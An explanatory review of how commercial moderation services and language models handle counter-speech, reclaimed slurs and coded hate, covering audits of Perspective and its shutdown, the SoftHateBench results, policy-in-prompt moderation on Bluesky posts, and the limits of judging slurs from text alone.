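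The six judges in *PersonaHate* agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 87% of 400 texts. Four of the judges had also written some of the texts, so they weren't fully independent. On the 281 texts where the annotators were unanimous, the judges matched them 98% of the time. The published figures imply that they matched the majority on only about 61% of the other 119. Automatic checking therefore works well for clear cases, and people could concentrate on the rest. Minimal edits probably produce more of these difficult cases than writing new texts does, because a small change often leaves a text close to the boundary between hateful and harmless.

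## How do moderation services and language models handle counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and coded hate?

Smaller platforms often send their users' posts to a commercial service that returns scores. They have no access to the training data, so they can't improve the classifier by adding better examples. These services have difficulty with counter-speech, which answers hate and often quotes it, and with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. Both look hateful but usually aren't. The services also have difficulty with coded hate, which looks harmless because it attacks a group without slurs or open insults.

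### Five commercial services

In a 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues used four English datasets to send about five million queries to Perspective and the moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. ToxiGen, written by GPT-3, and SBIC, a collection of real posts, mainly test implicit hate. HateXplain and Civil Comments contain more explicit abuse. The table shows the error rates on two of the datasets.

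| Service | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | HateXplain: hateful texts missed | HateXplain: harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 75.4% | 1.2% | 20.6% | 42.3% |
| OpenAI | 33.2% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 41.1% |
| Amazon | 51.9% | 7.2% | 20.0% | 44.2% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 61.2% |
| Google | 35.5% | 39.1% | 4.0% | 76.8% |

OpenAI's 33.2% miss rate on hateful texts is probably a mistake. Half of the ToxiGen sample was hateful, so a service's accuracy should be 100% minus the average of its two error rates. The published figures for the other four services fit this formula. For OpenAI, the formula gives 81%, but the published accuracy is 70%. If that accuracy is correct, the service missed about 54% of the hateful texts.

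Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts partly because the threshold was too high for that dataset. Its AUC was 0.83, the second highest of the five, which means it usually scored hateful texts above harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts, but it would also have flagged more harmless posts on HateXplain, where Perspective already wrongly flagged 42% of them.

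Perspective had an AUC of 0.97 on Civil Comments and between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets. Its developer, Jigsaw, had published Civil Comments and advertised AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on its own test data. Commercial services, like research models, can therefore do worse on unfamiliar data.

Google's service severely over-flagged texts about some groups. Of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, 200 of them harmless, it flagged 385, including at least 185 of the harmless ones.

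### Which words cause the errors?

Hartmann and colleagues tested whether group names caused false alarms by replacing names of marginalised groups with names of dominant ones, using 34 pairs of words, and comparing the scores. The word "gay" raised the average score by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Words for Latino people mostly scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

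The swaps generally changed scores more in harmless sentences. A hateful sentence already has a high score, so a group's name can't raise it much further. The names may affect scores because of the services' training data. If that data resembles HateXplain, most of its sentences that name a marginalised group are hateful. In HateXplain, 85% of sentences containing a name on the researchers' list were hateful.

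The researchers also used SHAP, which hides different combinations of words to estimate how much each word contributes to the score. They applied it only to texts that the services had misclassified. Words such as "gay" and "muslim" pushed harmless texts towards being labelled hateful, while "lucky", "brave" and "health" pushed hateful texts towards being labelled harmless.

Two of the researchers then sorted 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses by cause. Counter-speech accounted for 6% to 9% of each service's false alarms, and reclaimed slurs for up to 10%. Neutral or descriptive statements about a group caused more, from 22% of Perspective's false alarms to 53% of Google's. These figures depend on how much of each kind of text the datasets contain, so they don't show that the services handle counter-speech better than neutral statements.

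Among the misses, 19% to 28% were implicit hate, and another 8% to 15% referred to the target by an indirect or unfamiliar name. The researchers sometimes agreed with the service rather than the dataset, judging that 2% to 13% of the apparent false alarms were hateful and that 7% to 12% of the apparent misses were not.

### The end of Perspective

The tests ran from March to August 2024, and the services may behave differently now. Amazon, Microsoft and Jigsaw did not disclose the dates of their models, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the models have changed. OpenAI now offers its moderation model as "omni-moderation-latest" and can replace the model without changing the name.

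Jigsaw will run Perspective until 31 December 2026 and then close it, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The company won't help users move to another service. It attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a separate tool and a change in its own mission.

The closure of Perspective means that many published results can no longer be reproduced. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers and found 140 that used Perspective as a measuring instrument. Of these, 50 measured toxicity in online discussions, 29 filtered training text for language models and 61 evaluated the models or their output.

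Perspective was an unstable measure of toxicity even while it was running, because Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues describe how Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version to rescore the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed in the other direction, which almost halved the number labelled toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark.

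The same tool could also affect a language model in both training and evaluation. If a developer uses Perspective to remove "toxic" text from the training data, the model is trained on less of the harmless African American English that Perspective wrongly flags. If the developer then uses Perspective to evaluate the model, the evaluation won't detect this loss.

Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the archive to check old results on those texts, but not to score new ones. To compare a new language model with an older one, they will have to score both models' output with another classifier. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or an open model whose exact version anyone can rerun.

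### Hate without hateful words

Newer language models still miss a lot of coded hate. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested 12 systems on 4,745 hateful posts and three milder-sounding versions of each. The first version presents the hostile view as a reasonable argument. The second also replaces the group's name with a coded reference, and the third relies on insinuation and disclaimers. The table gives the share of posts that the systems recognised as hateful. The last column gives the share, in a sample of 500 posts for each version, where at least two of three human annotators thought a hostile view could be inferred.

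| Version | Average of 12 systems | GPT-5-mini | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | 76.8% | 91.6% | – |
| Reasonable-sounding argument | 43.5% | 70.4% | 85.0% |
| Coded reference to the group | 32.9% | 49.4% | 76.0% |
| Insinuation and disclaimers | 21.2% | 49.8% | 64.0% |

The drop is large, but some of it comes from texts that people didn't find hateful either. On the hardest version, GPT-5-mini was 50 points below a perfect score but 14 points below the human figure. The main test also contained no harmless texts, so a system that flagged every argument about crime or immigration would have scored 100%. The results therefore can't show which system best distinguishes prejudice from ordinary political debate.

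Su and colleagues argue that the models fail because they don't work out the unstated steps of the argument. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, recognised 23% of the hardest posts, and 92% after the researchers added the unstated premise. That fits their explanation, but the premise is an openly negative claim about the group, so the model may have reacted to that claim without following the argument.

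### Putting the policy in the prompt

Platforms that replace Perspective with a language model can write their own rules into the prompt. These rules can be long. Bluesky's policy has about 3,000 words and Meta's about 26,000, according to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026).

Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to several models and tested them on real posts, many with images. On 1,000 posts drawn at random, of which 2.7% were unsafe, the results were:

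| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The models found far more unsafe posts than Bluesky had, but Bluesky had raised no false alarms. The sample contained only about 25 unsafe posts, so each one changes recall by about four percentage points. The difference in recall between Gemini and GPT-5.6 is about two posts.

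Detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25% compared with bare definitions. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) reports smaller gains from fuller rules. Average F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.79 for one small model and from 0.81 to 0.83 for another, with the largest gains in subjective categories such as harassment.

It is less clear how much detailed rules help with hate speech. Bluesky's human moderators handle rudeness, intolerance and threats, and their rules aren't public. The detailed rules in the test came from the company that automates Bluesky's other labels, such as those for sexual content and self-harm.

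The models usually agreed with each other. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had an agreement score of 0.78, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 reached 0.82 when the researchers gave them past decisions as examples. Agreement doesn't prove the models were right, since they may share mistakes.

When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision, and they agreed on only 40% of the posts that one model labeled rude and the other labeled safe. A longer policy may not settle such cases if people can't agree on how to apply it.

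Specialised safety models were harder to adapt. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, scored an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts under its own policy and 0.24 under Bluesky's. The general model it was built from scored 0.44 under Bluesky's policy.

Cost may also limit what can replace Perspective, which was free. Running Gemini over the benchmark's roughly 4,000 posts cost $26 to $49, depending on the length of the policy. At that rate, the 500 million requests that Perspective handled daily at its peak would cost $3 million to $6 million a day. Text without images would presumably cost less.

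### Does the model follow the policy?

A written policy is useful only if it can change the model's decisions. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tested this with two small, older models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They first asked the models to remove or allow 500 tweets from the Davidson dataset without a policy. They then added either a lenient policy, which removes only explicit dehumanisation, or a strict one, which removes all offensive language.

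The lenient policy changed 51% of Llama's original decisions to remove a tweet and 73% of Mistral's. The strict policy changed 48% of Llama's original decisions to allow a tweet and 58% of Mistral's. Barreto and colleagues interpret the unchanged decisions as resistance to the operator's instructions.

That interpretation exaggerates the problem, because many of the original decisions were already right under the new policy. Llama had allowed 127 tweets, but 99 of these were labelled neither hateful nor offensive, so there was little reason to remove them even under the strict policy. Llama changed 61 of the 127 decisions. Only 28 of the tweets were labelled hateful or offensive, so at least 33 of the changes affected the other 99. Much of what the researchers count as obedience was therefore probably over-flagging.

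Showing a model similar past decisions can also change how many texts it flags without improving its ability to tell violations from acceptable posts. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, found that this often happened with Laya, one of the two models they tested, though the past decisions generally helped the other, Jev. Both models read instructions in ordinary language but return only a choice or a score. One of the five benchmarks was based on Facebook's hate speech policy.

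### Reclaimed slurs

A policy that allows reclaimed slurs still depends on the model recognising them. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested this recognition on 300 English posts, each containing one of three slurs, which target Black people, gay men, and women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The audit covered four general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), four moderation systems (OpenAI's service, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), and Perspective for comparison.

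Chance and Chang measured how well each system agreed with the annotators' majority verdict using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The annotators considered about 59% of the posts reclaimed. Suppose a system labels half of the posts reclaimed and agrees with the annotators on 60% of them. By chance, the two would agree on 0.59 × 0.5 + 0.41 × 0.5 = 50%, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20. A system that labeled every post reclaimed would agree on 59%, but its kappa would be 0 because the agreement expected by chance would also be 59%.

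Across the three slurs, the systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the slur against women. For the slur against Black people, every kappa was negative except Llama 3's, which was 0.04. With 100 posts for each slur, values this close to zero can't show which system is better, but none of the systems was reliable.

WildGuard flagged every post that used a reclaimed slur. Its developers built it mainly to judge requests to chatbots, so this result is little evidence of how well it does that job, but it shows the risk of using such a model to moderate social media. Most of the other systems are old, and the audit didn't include the current models that do well on HateCheck.

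ShieldGemma improved the most when Chance and Chang added guidance. After they told it that reclaimed language did not violate the policy, its F1 for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, which is still below the 0.74 that a system would get by labelling every post reclaimed. The guidance lowered ShieldGemma's violation scores by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones.

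Chance and Chang conclude that ShieldGemma became more permissive without getting better at distinguishing the two uses. The higher F1 is no evidence that it got better, but the larger drop for reclaimed posts could mean that it improved slightly. Comparing AUC before and after would help to settle this.

Of the other systems, Gemma 2 corrected more mistakes than it introduced when given definitions, while Llama 3 and WildChat introduced more than they corrected. The models also began to repeat the definitions in their explanations, even using words from the definition of reclaimed speech to explain why a post was derogatory.

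### When the text doesn't say who is speaking

Classifiers can't avoid some of these mistakes by analyzing the text better. Suppose the same short greeting containing a slur appears in 100 posts, 70 from friends within the targeted group and 30 from outsiders attacking it. A classifier that is given only the text must label all 100 posts the same way. If it allows them, it misses 30 attacks, and if it removes them, it takes down 70 friendly posts. More training data or a larger model can't reduce the errors below 30.

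The models did poorly on reclaimed slurs partly because they lacked information about the speaker, but they were also bad at judging how a member of the targeted group would use the word. The annotators had labelled each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, and the longer prompt that Chance and Chang gave the general models included the same assumption. Even so, only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service, both with the longer prompt, beat the 59% accuracy that a system would get by labelling every post as reclaimed.

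That assumption also makes the labels a less certain guide to real posts. Nearly half of the 300 posts came from the four-round English dataset, whose contributors wrote texts to fool a classifier. The labels for those posts describe what the slur would mean if a group member had written it, not what the actual writer meant.

Knowing the speaker's identity wouldn't settle every case either. Chance and Chang point out that members of a group can use a slur to insult each other. The speakers' relationship and the rest of the conversation also matter.

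Counter-speech is often easier to classify, because someone who quotes hate usually says what is wrong with it. Perspective and the language models tested in 2026 were given only the text. Perspective wrongly flagged most of the HateCheck examples that quote hate to denounce it, but even the weakest language model got most of them right. A short reply such as "You should be ashamed" is harder to judge, because its meaning depends on the post it answers. Majumdar and colleagues tested each post without its conversation, which they name as a limitation, especially for judging rudeness.

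To detect coded hate, a classifier needs to know the code, which it can learn from other posts or an updated policy. If the expression also has an innocent meaning, the author's earlier posts may be the only clue to the intended meaning.

Hartmann and colleagues (2026) recommend that future tools take account of the speaker, the target and the conversation, but warn that this means storing more personal data about people who are especially vulnerable to its misuse. They suggest that a tool should at least report when context is missing instead of scoring the text as if context didn't matter.

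Chance and Chang recommend that human reviewers make any decision that depends on who is speaking. Those reviewers would also need to see the conversation and know the community's language. A moderator who sees only the text of the greeting can't tell the 70 friendly posts from the 30 attacks either.
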